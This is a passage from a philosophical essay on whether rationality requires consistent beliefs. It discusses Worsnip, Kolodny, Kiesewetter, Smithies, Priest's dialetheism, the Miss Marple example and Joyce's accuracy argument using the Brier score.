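Ravi fails the first condition, because his beliefs are not both true in any possible world. The second condition deals with missing attitudes. If Ali has no view on whether he can fly, he is still coherent, because there is a possible world where both of his beliefs about Superman are true and he has no view. He becomes incoherent if he also wants to have a true belief about whether he can fly. In any world where his beliefs about Superman are true, he can fly, so he would have to believe that he can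 fly to get what he wants. Fullhart and Martinez conclude that rationality does not require closure as such.

The two accounts disagree about other cases too. Fabian could be attractive despite the evidence, so both of his beliefs could be true, and Fullhart and Martinez can count him as incoherent only by adding that a belief fits the world only if it is knowledge. Worsnip counts him as incoherent without that addition. The preface author's beliefs cannot all be true, so Fullhart and Martinez count them as incoherent. But most authors can acknowledge that their book probably contains a mistake without feeling any need to withdraw a particular claim, so their beliefs are not incoherent by Worsnip's test.

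Fullhart and Martinez's account explains more simply why Ravi would change his mind. He would see that he could not be right about both things. But this explanation may create a problem for defenders of a direct requirement. If beliefs clash because they cannot all be true, it is natural to think that people should avoid the clash because they should avoid false beliefs.

### Logic as part of what thinking is

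An older tradition connects consistency with thought itself. Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours and said this would be "a hitherto unknown type of madness". The comparison between logic and the rules of chess comes from the same tradition, and on this view thinkers must be able to recognise their logical mistakes.

Donald Davidson reached a similar view by asking how we find out what other people think. Suppose a man who wants a beer walks to the fridge. We take him to believe that there is beer in the fridge because that belief and his wish together make sense of what he does. If his attitudes did not have to fit together, we could just as well say that he believes the only beer is in the garage. Davidson concluded that we cannot interpret people without assuming that they are largely rational.

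Many readers took Davidson to mean that to interpret people, we must assume they mostly believe what they have good reason to believe. Worsnip thinks we need to assume only that people are disposed to make their attitudes fit together when they are fully aware of them. If a man goes to the fridge for a beer, we can tell that he believes there is beer in it, even if he is relying on a vague memory and his brother has already drunk it.

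This would give consistency a basis that does not depend on the value of truth. But it does not obviously produce a requirement that covers every belief. Ravi can be muddled about taxes and still be easy to interpret, because we can use his other beliefs to work out where he is muddled.

### People who reject classical logic

All three accounts have trouble with people who knowingly accept what classical logic rules out. Followers of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer are an example. Brouwer held that a mathematical statement is true only if a mental construction proves it. In his theory of the real numbers, one can prove that not every real number is either equal to zero or not equal to zero. By classical standards this denies a logical truth, so the belief is inconsistent on its own. Brouwer's followers know this and are not inclined to give the belief up.

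W. V. Quine argued that people who try to deny a law of logic only change the subject, because they no longer mean the same thing by words like "or" and "not". This is plausible for Brouwer, since anyone who asserts "*p* or *q*" in his sense claims to have a method for finding out which of the two holds. He denies only that such a method exists for every real number, and a classical logician can agree with him.

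Graham Priest's position is harder to explain away. He defends dialetheism, the view that some contradictions are true, and his main example is the sentence "This sentence is not true". Most logicians look for a flaw in the reasoning that leads from this sentence to a contradiction, but Priest accepts that the sentence is both true and not true, and he means "not" in the ordinary sense.

In classical logic a contradiction implies every proposition, so Priest needs a different logic. In the one he proposed in 1979, a sentence can be true, false or both, and an argument is valid if its conclusion is at least true whenever its premises are. Suppose *p* is both true and false. Then not-*p* is also both, so *p* and not-*p* are each at least true. "The moon is made of cheese" is only false, so the argument from *p* and not-*p* to that conclusion is invalid. In this logic, then, a contradiction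 does not imply every proposition.

Priest has defended contradictory beliefs in print for decades, evidently knowingly. Worsnip replies that dialetheists can certainly believe that there are true contradictions, but he finds it hard to make sense of someone who consciously believes a particular *p* and also its negation. He argues that every theory of belief implies that some people, including sophisticated ones, are wrong about what they believe. He adds that anyone who finds Priest's beliefs easy to understand will probably not think Priest incoherent, and will conclude that the ban on contradictory beliefs has exceptions.

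The first part of the reply is hard to accept. Although people can be wrong about their own beliefs, Priest argues from the contradiction, defends it against objections and fits his other views around it, which is about as much as anyone does with a belief. The second part raises a bigger problem than it seems to, because on Worsnip's original account attitudes clash only if *everyone* who has them is disposed to revise them. A single dialetheist without the disposition is therefore enough to show that believing *p* and believing not-*p* do not always clash. Worsnip could instead say that Priest has the disposition but his own philosophical arguments block it, since Worsnip allows that some dispositions of this kind can be blocked.

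For Fullhart and Martinez, coherence depends on which worlds are logically possible. They assume that *p* is either true or false and never both, which makes Priest incoherent. But if Priest's logic is correct, both of his beliefs are true in some possible worlds, and he is coherent. We would then have to settle a dispute about logic before we could tell whether two beliefs clash, whereas Ravi's case seemed so persuasive because we didn't have to settle anything first.

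The comparison with chess also fails. Priest does not recognise his contradiction as a mistake when people point it out, yet he is plainly thinking. Davidson's version is compatible with his case, because an interpreter can make sense of one contradiction against a background of consistent beliefs, but that version never supported a ban on all contradictions.

Priest would agree that Ravi has gone wrong. Priest thinks true contradictions are rare and that people need a special argument before accepting one, and there is no such argument about income tax. But this criticism depends on the subject and the evidence, so if Priest is right, holding contradictory beliefs is not enough by itself to make someone irrational.

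Priest does think that nobody can accept and reject the same proposition at once, and for him rejecting *p* is more than accepting not-*p*. Some philosophers hold that a genuine requirement must be possible to break. If they and Priest are both right, a ban on accepting and rejecting the same proposition is not a genuine requirement, though it might seem to be one that everyone could share.

### Kolodny's challenge

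Even if some beliefs clash, it is a further question why anyone should care. Kolodny (2005), in *Why be rational?*, argues that people have no general reason to do what rationality requires. Applied to consistency, his central challenge runs as follows:

1. If the requirement to be consistent has real authority, there is always a reason to be consistent.
2. This reason comes either from something else that consistency helps to achieve or from consistency itself.
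3. Nothing else can supply the reason in every case.
4. Consistency itself cannot supply it, because valuing consistency for its own sake is a fetish.
5. So there is not always a reason to be consistent, and the requirement has no real authority.

Philosophers have tried to refute the third premise by arguing that people need attitudes that fit together to be agents, to govern their own lives or to be intelligible to others. For any of these proposals to succeed, consistency must always serve the proposed aim, and everyone must always have a reason to pursue it. Ravi's mistake about taxes does not stop him from running his own life or making sense to his neighbours, so these aims give him little reason to correct it. Even a successful proposal would not help Broome or Worsnip, because it would make the requirement depend on another aim, so they have to resist the first or fourth premise instead.

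The charge of fetishism in the fourth premise is that consistency has no value apart from what it brings with it. Valuing it for itself would then be a mistake, like a miser's love of banknotes for themselves. Ali could become consistent by deciding that he can fly, but it is hard to see what he would gain. He would have one more absurd belief, and he would injure himself if he acted on it.

Broome believes that the requirements of rationality are themselves reasons. *The Normativity of Rationality*, an article on his work, notes that he spends a chapter rejecting arguments for this view and admits to having none of his own.

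The first premise is open to doubt. Worsnip points out that some requirements, such as those of Victorian etiquette or of French grammar in 1931, are genuine even if nobody has a reason to obey them. People can be right or wrong about what these requirements are. They exist by convention, and the ban on contradictory beliefs apparently does not, but it could instead rest on facts about what it is to have a belief. One could then accept Kolodny's conclusion and still call Ravi irrational, in the sense that he is hard to make sense of. But "irrational" normally expresses a serious criticism, and this sense of the word would not explain why.

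Kolodny attributes the appearance of authority to people's beliefs about their reasons. If Ravi thinks the evidence shows that income taxes are illegitimate, he will feel that he has to believe this, because he feels the force of the reasons he thinks he has. This explanation works well for people like Fabian, who go against their own view of the evidence, but less well for plain inconsistency, because Ravi could have inconsistent beliefs without having any views about his evidence. It also doesn't explain why people who don't share his beliefs about his reasons criticise him.

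### Does consistency have a place in deliberation?

Kolodny has another argument, about what people should think about when they make up their minds. Daoust (2023), in *Coherence, First-Personal Deliberation, and Crossword Puzzles*, reconstructs it with help from Worsnip:

1. If consistency matters, people should take it into account when they deliberate.
2. It is not a reason of the ordinary kind, because the fact that two beliefs are inconsistent does not tell us which of them is true.
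3. It is not like a bribe either. An offer of money to believe that Donald is smart would at least make the belief worth having, but consistent beliefs are not always worth having.
4. Counting consistency in addition to the evidence would be counting the same thing twice.
5. So people should not take consistency into account, and it does not matter.

The fourth premise needs explaining, because it is usually fine to have more reasons than you need. A juror convinced by five witnesses can listen to ten more. But suppose you believe *p* because you have conclusive evidence for it. If you then count the fact that believing *p* makes you consistent with your view of the evidence as a further point in favour of *p*, you give the evidence more weight than it has.

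Worsnip accepts that consistency should not count among the reasons for or against a particular belief. But before people weigh reasons, they settle what their options are, and he thinks inconsistency is a reason to exclude a combination of beliefs from those options. A review of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives an example: we treat whether to believe *p* and whether to believe not-*p* as one question, rather than deciding the first and then starting afresh on the second.

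This describes ordinary deliberation accurately, and it somewhat weakens the fetishism charge. Ravi only has to stop treating "all taxes are illegitimate, but income taxes are fine" as a possible answer. He does not have to admire consistency or aim at it. But the description fits small sets of beliefs best, because larger sets soon have too many combinations for anyone to sort in advance. It also leaves open why inconsistent answers should be off-limits. If the reason is that they cannot be true, consistency again depends on truth.

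### A reason that needs no further ground

The most direct way to resist the charge of fetishism is to reject the demand for a further justification. H. A. Prichard argued in 1912 that asking for a reason to be moral is a mistake, because morality needs no support from anything else. Nicholas Southwood takes a similar view of rationality in *Vindicating the normativity of rationality*. He thinks philosophers should explain what rational requirements are in a way that shows why they have authority, instead of looking for an independent reason to be rational.

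On his own account, the requirements are demands that arise from a person's standpoint, and someone who complies with them honours their own authority over how they see things. Ravi's critics do not need to appeal to any value he might reject, because the demand that he sort out his beliefs about taxes comes from his own standpoint.

Coons and Faraci, in *First-personal authority and the normativity of rationality* (2010), reply that demands of a personal standpoint cannot both give people reasons and resemble the requirements of rationality. They also think that Southwood's view lets people create reasons by adopting beliefs. For example, Ali believes that he is Superman, and if his standpoint has authority, he seems to have a reason to believe that he can fly. Southwood could say that a standpoint only has authority to forbid combinations of beliefs, but he would then have to explain why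 it has authority over combinations and not over the individual beliefs. The comparison with morality is also doubtful. Most people find it obvious that they should not be cruel, whatever else is true, but it is less obvious that Ali should be consistent even if he does it by believing that he can fly.

### Pressure instead of rules

Another way to keep the idea that attitudes rationally constrain one another is to treat the constraints as pressures that come in degrees, as Fogal does. In the Superman case, Fogal holds that any two of the three beliefs create pressure against the third, and about equally, so the person has to give up one of them but no particular one. When a person has no view on whether he can fly, there is pressure to believe it and no comparable pressure the other way. Fogal does not call this person irrational, because he may not have connected his other beliefs yet.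 But once he considers the question, structural rationality favours the answer that he can fly, given his other beliefs.

Worsnip objects that this makes structural rationality push people to add new mistakes to old ones. His own wide-scope requirement avoids this because people can always satisfy it by dropping the original mistaken belief. Worsnip allows that some combinations are more incoherent than others, but leans towards the view that any incoherence makes a person structurally irrational. Fogal objects that if incoherence comes in degrees, it would be more natural for irrationality to do so too.

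Treating consistency as a pressure rather than a rule makes exceptions easier to accept. Someone like Priest could feel pressure against believing a contradiction and still have arguments that outweigh it. But Kolodny's challenge applies to pressures as well as to rules, since Ali can ask why he should give in to a pressure that comes from a belief he should not have formed.

### Consistency together with other norms

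All these replies assume that consistency must be justified on its own. *Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* (2026), a paper in *Synthese*, rejects that assumption and offers what it calls a "nonseparable" defence. It argues that requirements of coherence may have no authority on their own, but that coherence plays an important part in many theories of justification and of responding to evidence, and that this part cannot be isolated from the rest.

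Daoust borrows an analogy from the philosopher Susan Haack that shows how such a defence could work. In a crossword, a good answer has to fit both its clue and the letters that cross it. The clues correspond to experience and the crossing answers to a person's other beliefs. A grid of interlocking words that don't fit the clues is worthless, as Kolodny would lead us to expect. But a solver who looks only at the clues and writes in answers whose letters conflict isn't solving the puzzle properly either, because a conflict between two answers is information about both.

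This answers the charge of fetishism, because nobody has to value consistency by itself. It also lets people consider consistency when they deliberate without counting anything twice, since fit with other beliefs is part of how they judge what their evidence supports. But the requirement is then no longer fully independent of the evidence. The crossing letters matter to the crossword solver because the other answers are probably right. If nothing supports Ali's belief that he is Superman, the fact that another belief fits it should carry no weight.

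## Consistency as a by-product of following the evidence

If it matters whether a belief fits another only because the other is probably right, consistency may not need a requirement of its own. Kolodny took this view in papers of 2007 and 2008, and Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord built it into general theories of rationality in books of 2017 and 2018. For two contradictory beliefs, the argument is short:

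1. You should believe a proposition only if your evidence supports it.
2. No body of evidence supports both *p* and not-*p*.
3. So if you believe both, you have at least one belief that you should not have.

Anyone with contradictory beliefs has therefore already broken the norm in the first premise. If we added a norm against contradiction, no one else would be breaking it.

The second premise may look false, because evidence often points both ways. A fingerprint may count against the butler while an alibi counts in his favour. But in the sense that matters here, evidence supports a proposition only if all of it together makes the proposition more probable than not. Declan Smithies uses this condition to defend the premise in *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence*. On any body of evidence, the two probabilities add up to 1:

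Pr(*p*) + Pr(not-*p*) = 1

The probabilities of two propositions that cannot both be true add up to at most 1, so evidence cannot make both more than 50% probable. Evidence that makes the butler's guilt 70% probable makes his innocence 30% probable, and evenly balanced evidence supports neither. The same reasoning applies to Ravi, who condemns all taxes but accepts income taxes. Whatever he has read about taxes, at least one of his beliefs lacks support.

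The argument requires only that a rational belief have a probability above one half, and it doesn't assume that this is enough. Someone who thinks that rational belief requires a probability of 0.99 can therefore accept the argument too.

Worsnip's review of Kiesewetter's book, *The Normativity of Rationality*, explains why Kiesewetter wants a derivation like this. Kiesewetter thinks that inconsistent people are always irrational. He also agrees with Kolodny that nobody has a reason to avoid inconsistency as such, and he doubts there can be rational requirements that people have no reason to meet. These three claims seem to conflict, but they are compatible if inconsistent people always go against other reasons, the ones their evidence provides.

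Kiesewetter ties rationality to the reasons that a person's evidence provides, rather than to all the facts or to the person's beliefs. Lois is not irrational to eat contaminated fish if she has no way of knowing that it is contaminated, so rationality cannot depend on all the facts. It cannot depend on beliefs alone either. If your evidence strongly suggests that a glass contains petrol and you obstinately believe that it is gin and tonic, drinking it is irrational even though it fits your beliefs. Tying reasons to beliefs alone would also make the derivation of consistency from reasons circular, because responding to those reasons would amount to little more than making one's attitudes fit together.

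Kiesewetter and Lord also use the derivation to define structural irrationality. As Fink (2023) explains in *The Essence of Structural Irrationality*, they hold that attitudes are structurally irrational if having them together guarantees that at least one goes against a decisive reason. This would explain why Ravi's critics don't need to know his evidence.

Kiesewetter does not want to call people irrational whenever they fall slightly short of what their reasons require, so he counts attitudes as irrational only when they guarantee some shortfall, however slight. Worsnip objects that many serious failures would then not count as irrational, because the attitudes alone do not guarantee a failure. Kiesewetter could count serious failures as irrational too, but he would then have two kinds of irrationality, which he set out to avoid.

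### Why there seems to be a separate requirement

Kolodny (2008), in *Why Be Disposed to Be Coherent?*, calls the belief in separate requirements of coherence the "Myth of Formal Coherence". He thinks people who follow their reasons will have coherent attitudes anyway. But he still has to explain why so many people believe the myth.

Part of Kolodny's explanation is that contradictory beliefs are easier to detect than other unsupported ones. A person who has misjudged the evidence on a single question may have no way of noticing. But Kolodny holds that someone who believes both *p* and not-*p* is always in a position to know that she does, and so to know that she believes at least one of them without sufficient reason. She can work this out without looking at the evidence again, so the fault seems to have nothing to do with evidence.

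Rosa (2022), in *Coherence and Knowability*, compares inconsistency on this view to a red alarm. A fire alarm matters because it signals a fire, but it may not show which room is burning. Similarly, inconsistency can show Ravi that one of his beliefs lacks support without showing which. This would explain why the consistency requirement seems to have wide scope.

Hawthorne, Isaacs and Lasonen-Aarnio (2021), in *The Rationality of Epistemic Akrasia*, object that people do not always know what they believe. In one of their examples, a person is 79% confident that the Yankees will reach the World Series and thinks that 75% confidence is enough for belief. If belief takes 80%, this person mistakenly thinks that they believe it. People could overlook contradictory beliefs in similar ways. If so, Kolodny has not fully explained what distinguishes inconsistent people from others who are mistaken.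 His derivation still holds, though, because it does not depend on anyone noticing the contradiction.

### When the evidence permits more than one answer

The derivation of consistency from following the evidence fails if the evidence can permit each of two conflicting attitudes. Credences of 0.61 in rain and 0.4 in no rain seem to be such a case, because the evidence permits each but they are incoherent together.

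Contradictory beliefs raise the same problem if the evidence does not determine a single probability for each proposition. The two careful jurors who reach opposite verdicts might weigh the testimony differently, and so put the probability of guilt at 0.7 and 0.3. A third juror who reached both verdicts could then defend each by citing a permitted way of weighing the testimony.

Kiesewetter's theory assumes that evidence never leaves this kind of choice, but Worsnip points out that Kiesewetter does not argue for this assumption. Kiesewetter grants only that people may choose whether to form beliefs about matters that don't interest them.

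Lord offers a different reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on structural rationality, he suggests that adopting one attitude can change a person's reasons for another. This works most naturally for plans. Before you decide to go to the supermarket, you may be free not to get on your bike. Once you intend to go and know you need the bike, your reasons require you to get on it. Similarly, settling on a credence of 0.61 in rain might give you a reason to have a credence of exactly 0.39 in no rain. But only your credence in rain, not the weather evidence, favours 0.39 over 0.4, so it is hard to see how this reason differs from a requirement of probabilistic coherence.

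A defender could instead say that all of a person's attitudes must fit a single permitted way of weighing the evidence. The third juror breaks this rule, and so does the person with the credences about rain. But the rule applies to combinations of attitudes, as Broome's and Worsnip's requirements do, and no longer to whether the evidence supports each attitude. Whether it counts as a norm of evidence or of consistency is then partly a matter of labelling.

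Kiesewetter's answer to permissive cases concerns only means and ends. He says that people who intend an end but not the means risk wasting effort on something they will never complete. He accepts that when this reason is absent or outweighed, the combination is not irrational. Worsnip notes that extending the answer to beliefs would base consistency on its practical advantages, an approach Kiesewetter rejects elsewhere in the book.

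### Good and bad ways of handling evidence

Another way to deal with permissive cases is to judge how a person handles evidence in general. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio, who derives structural rationality from substantive rationality, thinks that inconsistent people reveal a bad disposition. Smithies borrows her idea of dispositions to explain a difference between three detectives whose shared evidence about a death is neutral between murder and suicide.

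- Amy suspends judgement.
- Beth believes that it was murder and not suicide.
- Carl believes that it was murder and also that it was suicide, although he knows that it cannot have been both.

Only Amy follows the evidence, and Beth and Carl each have two unsupported beliefs. But Beth seems to be doing better than Carl. Smithies asks us to suppose that the case is hard and easily confused with a simpler one where the evidence clearly points to murder. Beth would get the simpler case right and Carl would not, so she is better at responding to evidence. Smithies says that if Beth's beliefs fitted together only by luck, he would no longer think she was doing better.

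The same idea can explain what is wrong with credences of 0.61 and 0.4. Someone who settles the two separately may stay within the permitted range today, but forming credences this way will eventually take them outside it. The drawback of this explanation is that a good reasoner can slip once and end up with inconsistent beliefs, so inconsistency would be only a symptom of irrationality, and sometimes a misleading one.

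The idea also conflicts with Fogal and Worsnip's verdict that Tim, who concludes that he can fly, is in one way more rational than his brother Tom, who admits that he cannot. Tom's belief about flying responds to his failed attempts, while Tim's goes against the evidence. If they are judged by how they handle evidence, Tim may not be more rational in any way. People who still think Tim gets something right that Tom gets wrong have a reason to prefer a direct requirement of consistency.

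### Miss Marple's mistake

Worsnip argues that evidence can even require attitudes that clash. His main example, from *The Conflict of Evidence and Coherence* (2018), is about Miss Marple, a detective famous for her skill in assessing evidence. After a murder, she and Mabel, her great-niece and apprentice, search a mansion and find nothing that points to any particular suspect. As part of Mabel's training, Miss Marple always tells her afterwards what the clues support. This time she makes a rare mistake and says that the clues support believing that the vicar did it.

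The clues don't point to the vicar, so Mabel should suspend judgement about whether he did it. But an expert who is nearly always right has just told her that her evidence supports believing that he did it, and she should apparently believe the expert. If she follows her evidence on both questions, she will think that she ought to believe the vicar is guilty, but she will not believe it. Philosophers call this state akratic, which means that a person's beliefs go against her own view of what she should believe. It is a standard example of structural irrationality, yet Mabel seems to reach it by following her evidence.

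Miss Marple's remark is not itself evidence against the vicar, because she has not seen anything that Mabel has missed. She has only made a claim about what their shared clues show, and the clues do not show that he is guilty. So her remark gives Mabel no reason to believe that he is.

Mabel's beliefs are consistent, since she has no belief about whether the vicar is guilty. Her case is therefore a problem for the attempt to derive all of structural rationality from evidence, but not for the argument about *p* and not-*p*. Other examples of misleading evidence do bear on consistency. David Christensen imagines proving a theorem and checking the proof several times. A trusted colleague then reports that someone has been slipping people a drug that causes 99% of those who take it to make reasoning errors they don't notice. The report seems to be a good reason to doubt the theorem. But if the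 theorem is a truth of logic, its probability is 1, and any lower credence is probabilistically incoherent. In a simpler case from Smithies, an expert says that a truth of logic is false. Anyone who believes the expert has a belief that cannot be true.

Worsnip concludes that "ought" has two senses, one for following evidence and one for coherence, and that people sometimes cannot do what they ought in both senses. Smithies tests this with Adam Elga's example of a pilot who correctly works out that she has enough fuel for a scenic detour. She then gets misleading evidence that she is too short of oxygen to think clearly. Taking the detour would be reckless. But if the two senses of "ought" have no common measure, it makes no sense to ask which she had better follow.

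Smithies also finds a tension between this view and Worsnip's account of what makes attitudes clash. On that account, people who are fully aware of clashing attitudes are always disposed to give one up. If evidence can support clashing beliefs, nobody with such evidence could follow it perfectly while fully aware of what they believe, because the nature of belief would dispose them to give up one of the beliefs. It would then be odd to treat that disposition as a mark of rationality.

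According to Worsnip's review, Kiesewetter calls conflicts between evidence and coherence "absurd" but is committed to one himself. In Kiesewetter's example, a smoker cannot give up either the intention to smoke or the belief that this requires buying cigarettes. Kiesewetter concludes that the smoker still ought not to intend to buy any, so the smoker ought to have attitudes that clash. Ali would be in a similar position if he could not give up his beliefs about Superman. His failed attempts would still support the belief that he cannot fly, so he ought to have that belief and be inconsistent. Kiesewetter cannot answer that Ali ought to give up his beliefs about Superman instead, because he holds that people ought to do only what they can.

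### Evidence and coherence as one requirement

Smithies thinks that following the evidence and being coherent are the same requirement, so he rejects the assumption behind these conflicts. What a body of evidence supports depends partly on logic and probability, so consistency is already part of following the evidence. Coherence, on his view, also includes fitting one's experiences. He illustrates this with Magic Feldman, an imaginary person with the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. Magic Feldman's beliefs agree with one another but not with what he sees and hears, so he is irrational.

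Fogal and Worsnip reply that this stretches the idea of coherence too far. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives the example of a baseball fan who overestimates the evidence that the Orioles will win today. Her belief lacks sufficient support, but as long as she doesn't realise this, there is no conflict within her own view of the matter. If she counts as incoherent, the word no longer identifies what is peculiar about Ravi.

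Smithies argues that evidence and coherence cannot conflict because a person's evidence never misleads them about what it is or what it supports. He thinks that this evidence consists of facts about how things seem to them, which can mislead them about the world but not about how things seem. Facts about what a given body of evidence supports are necessary truths, like those of logic, so they are certain on any evidence. Mabel's evidence therefore makes it certain that the clues do not incriminate the vicar, whatever Miss Marple says.

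This implies that if every logician in the world assured an amateur that a theorem was false, the amateur's evidence would still make the theorem certain. Smithies makes this easier to accept by distinguishing ideal from non-ideal rationality. Suppose Holmes and Watson share complicated evidence that in fact incriminates the butler. Holmes sees this, but Watson knows that he cannot reliably assess such evidence. Ideally, Watson would believe that the butler is guilty. But people who try to follow an ideal rule may misapply it and end up further from the ideal than if they had followed a more cautious rule, so someone with Watson's limitations does better to suspend judgement. By this non-ideal standard, Mabel could sensibly trust her great-aunt, and the person who may have taken the drug could sensibly doubt the proof.

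Given this distinction, ideal thinkers who follow their evidence will be consistent. But Smithies accepts that for everyone else, non-ideal rationality sometimes requires departing from both evidence and coherence. Someone who doubts a truth of logic after hearing about the drug is probabilistically incoherent but is still doing what a person with human limitations should do.

Hawthorne and colleagues take the opposite approach to akratic beliefs, arguing that there is often nothing wrong with them. In one of their examples, you trust the philosopher Peter Unger, who tells you that knowledge is impossible, and you accept his view that beliefs are rational only if they rest on known reasons. You conclude that none of your beliefs are rational, but you keep them because you think nobody can do better. Hawthorne and colleagues don't find this irrational. If they are right, a theory that bases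 rationality on evidence need not explain what is wrong with every akratic combination, and Mabel may be no counterexample to it. But their argument does not help with the expert who denies a truth of logic, because the problem there is a belief that cannot be true.

### Sets of more than two beliefs

The proof that evidence cannot support both *p* and not-*p* does not extend to sets of three inconsistent beliefs. The cautious Ali has three such beliefs about Superman, each with a probability of about 0.67. Any two of them could be true together, so the three probabilities can add up to as much as 2, and all three can be above one half. A higher threshold for belief rules out inconsistent sets of three but still allows larger ones.

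Smithies holds that if *p* implies *q*, a person's evidence supports *q* at least as strongly as it supports *p*. This principle does not close the gap, because it covers only what follows from a single proposition. "I can fly" follows from Ali's two beliefs about Superman taken together, and the probability that both are true is only 0.33. The principle therefore guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.33, and the evidence can still favour the belief that Ali cannot fly.

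People who derive consistency from evidence can respond that belief requires more than high probability. The cautious Ali should then suspend judgement about at least one of the three propositions. But people who respond this way need to justify the extra requirement without assuming that beliefs must be consistent, because that is what they are trying to derive.

Those who derive consistency from following the evidence can instead accept that large sets of rational beliefs are sometimes inconsistent. Smithies notes that even if examples like the preface paradox undermine the consistency requirement on beliefs, logic still constrains credences through probabilistic coherence. Anyone who thinks that inconsistent people are always irrational will conclude that the derivation has failed. But Worsnip cannot object on those grounds, because he too thinks that the preface author is not structurally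 irrational.

### Beliefs that cannot all be knowledge

Rosa proposes to replace evidence with knowledge. On his view, incoherent beliefs are bad because they cannot all be knowledge. People can know only what is true, so nobody can know every member of an inconsistent set, whatever its size.

The proposal also explains some akratic beliefs that are difficult for Kolodny. Suppose you believe that aliens exist and also believe that your evidence does not support this. Both beliefs could be true, and many philosophers think that a misleading body of evidence could support both. But you cannot know both, because knowledge requires support from the evidence. If you know that aliens exist, your evidence does support this, so your second belief is false and cannot be knowledge.

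Sometimes the problem is a missing belief. In one of Rosa's examples, a person believes that Lucy is a feminist bank teller but does not believe that some bank tellers are feminists. This person might know the first proposition and not know the second simply because they have not formed the belief. Rosa therefore counts lacking a belief as a success only if the person is not in a position to know the proposition. Anyone who knows that Lucy is a feminist bank teller is in a position to know that some bank tellers are feminists, so having the first belief and lacking the second cannot both be successes.

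Mabel does not fit this pattern. People can know that their evidence supports the vicar's guilt even if he is innocent, and in that case they are not in a position to know that he is guilty. Believing that the evidence supports his guilt and having no belief about whether he is guilty can therefore both be successes. Mabel's combination is not incoherent by Rosa's test, although it is Worsnip's main example of a clash.

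The preface author is also a problem for Rosa, because her beliefs cannot all be knowledge, and that is the feature that is supposed to make incoherence bad. Rosa does not insist that every such set of beliefs is incoherent, and he leaves open whether the author is irrational. He suggests that "incoherent" is a technical term with unsettled boundaries, so any explanation will cover some cases that some philosophers would not count as incoherent. But this only settles what to call the author's beliefs. Rosa still has to either accept that she is at fault for holding beliefs that cannot all be knowledge, or explain why Ravi is at fault for this when she is not.

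Explaining what is wrong with plain inconsistency may not require any appeal to knowledge or evidence. Ravi's two beliefs cannot both be knowledge because they cannot both be true, and the fact that they cannot both be true could explain the problem by itself.

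## Consistency as a means to true belief

Ravi must be wrong in at least one of his two beliefs about taxes. The truth norm turns this observation into a criticism:

1. A belief is correct only if it is true.
2. If a set of beliefs is inconsistent, at least one of them is false.
3. So anyone with inconsistent beliefs has at least one incorrect belief.

The second step follows from the definition of inconsistency. Unlike Kolodny's argument from evidence, this argument works for sets of beliefs of any size. The cautious Ali's evidence makes each of his three beliefs about Superman probable, but one of them is still false. Ravi's critics also don't need to know which of his beliefs is false.

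### What the truth norm leaves out

This derivation does not make inconsistency a fault in itself. Someone who believes that Paris is in Spain and that Madrid is in Portugal has consistent beliefs, but both are false. Kolodny stresses that consistent beliefs can all be false, so consistency does not guarantee a better ratio of true to false beliefs.

Becoming consistent can even make the ratio worse. If Ali became consistent by deciding that he can fly, he would replace a true belief with a false one.

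False beliefs are not always irrational either. Lois was wrong to think her fish was safe, but not irrational. To link falsehood to irrationality, one might add that it is irrational to have beliefs *guaranteed* to include a false one. Shoaibi, in *Veritism and the Normativity of Logic*, rejects this principle because it would make the preface author irrational. One could restrict the principle to small sets of beliefs, but Shoaibi sees no independent reason to do so.

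Treating consistency as only a means to an end also raises a problem, because the requirement should then lapse when it does not serve that end. Phillips (2015), in *Instrumental Justification of Epistemic Coherence Requirements*, imagines a mad scientist who offers you a drug that would greatly improve your powers of deduction, but only if a brain scan shows that you believe both that seven is prime and that it is not. This one contradiction would bring you many true beliefs, so a person who cared only about truth would accept if they could. Yet the contradictory beliefs still seem irrational.

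Phillips thinks that such conflicts rest on a contentious assumption about which sets of beliefs count as alternatives. The scientist leaves you two options, but we can describe a third set of beliefs that contains all the new truths and only the true belief about seven. If we compare your beliefs with every possible set, not just the ones available to you, the contradiction is still a defect. The drawback is that we would then be judging you by a standard you cannot reach.

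### Joyce's argument about credences

The most developed attempt to base a requirement on truth concerns credences. In *Accuracy and Coherence* (2009), the philosopher James Joyce revises an argument he first published in 1998. A credence of 0.7 is neither true nor false, but it can be closer to the truth or further from it. Joyce compares credences to estimates. A guess about whether the top card of a shuffled pack is a spade is either right or wrong. But if you estimate the claim's truth value, with 1 for true and 0 for false, 1/4 is a sensible answer even though it cannot be exactly right.

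The Brier score is a common measure of this kind of accuracy. It is the sum, over all the propositions, of the squared difference between the credence and the truth value (1 for true, 0 for false). Lower scores are better, and a perfect score is 0.

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 in *p* and 0.6 in not-*p*. If *p* is true, the score is

(1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52.

If *p* is false, the two terms change places and the total is again 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 in both cases. The second pair is therefore more accurate whether or not *p* is true, and the person can work this out without any evidence about *p*. Decision theorists say that the second pair *dominates* the first.

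Dethier's *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic* gives a geometric explanation. On a graph with the credence in *p* on one axis and the credence in not-*p* on the other, the two perfect pairs are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the probabilistically coherent pairs form the straight line between them. The point (0.6, 0.6) lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.5, 0.5). By Pythagoras' theorem, (0.5, 0.5) is closer to both perfect pairs. The squared distance from (0.6, 0.6) to either perfect pair is 0.52, the sum of the squared distance to (0.5, 0.5), which is 0.02, and the squared distance from there to the perfect pair, which is 0.50.

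The general theorem covers credences in any finite set of propositions. For every probabilistically incoherent set of credences, some coherent set dominates it, meaning that the coherent set is more accurate in every possible world. No set of credences dominates a coherent set. Joyce adds the premise that dominated credences are irrational, and concludes that rational credences obey the axioms of probability.

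This argument succeeds in a case that was difficult for Kolodny, where someone has a credence of 0.61 that it will rain and 0.4 that it won't. Credences of 0.605 and 0.395 would be more accurate whether or not it rains. The improvement is only 0.00005, which fits the impression that the fault is real but tiny.

### What the theorem assumes

The Brier score is not the only measure for which the theorem holds. A suitable measure has four features:

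- Moving credences towards the truth always improves the score.
- A small change in a credence makes only a small change in the score.
- The total is the sum of the scores for the individual credences.
- People with probabilistically coherent credences expect their own credences to score better than any others.

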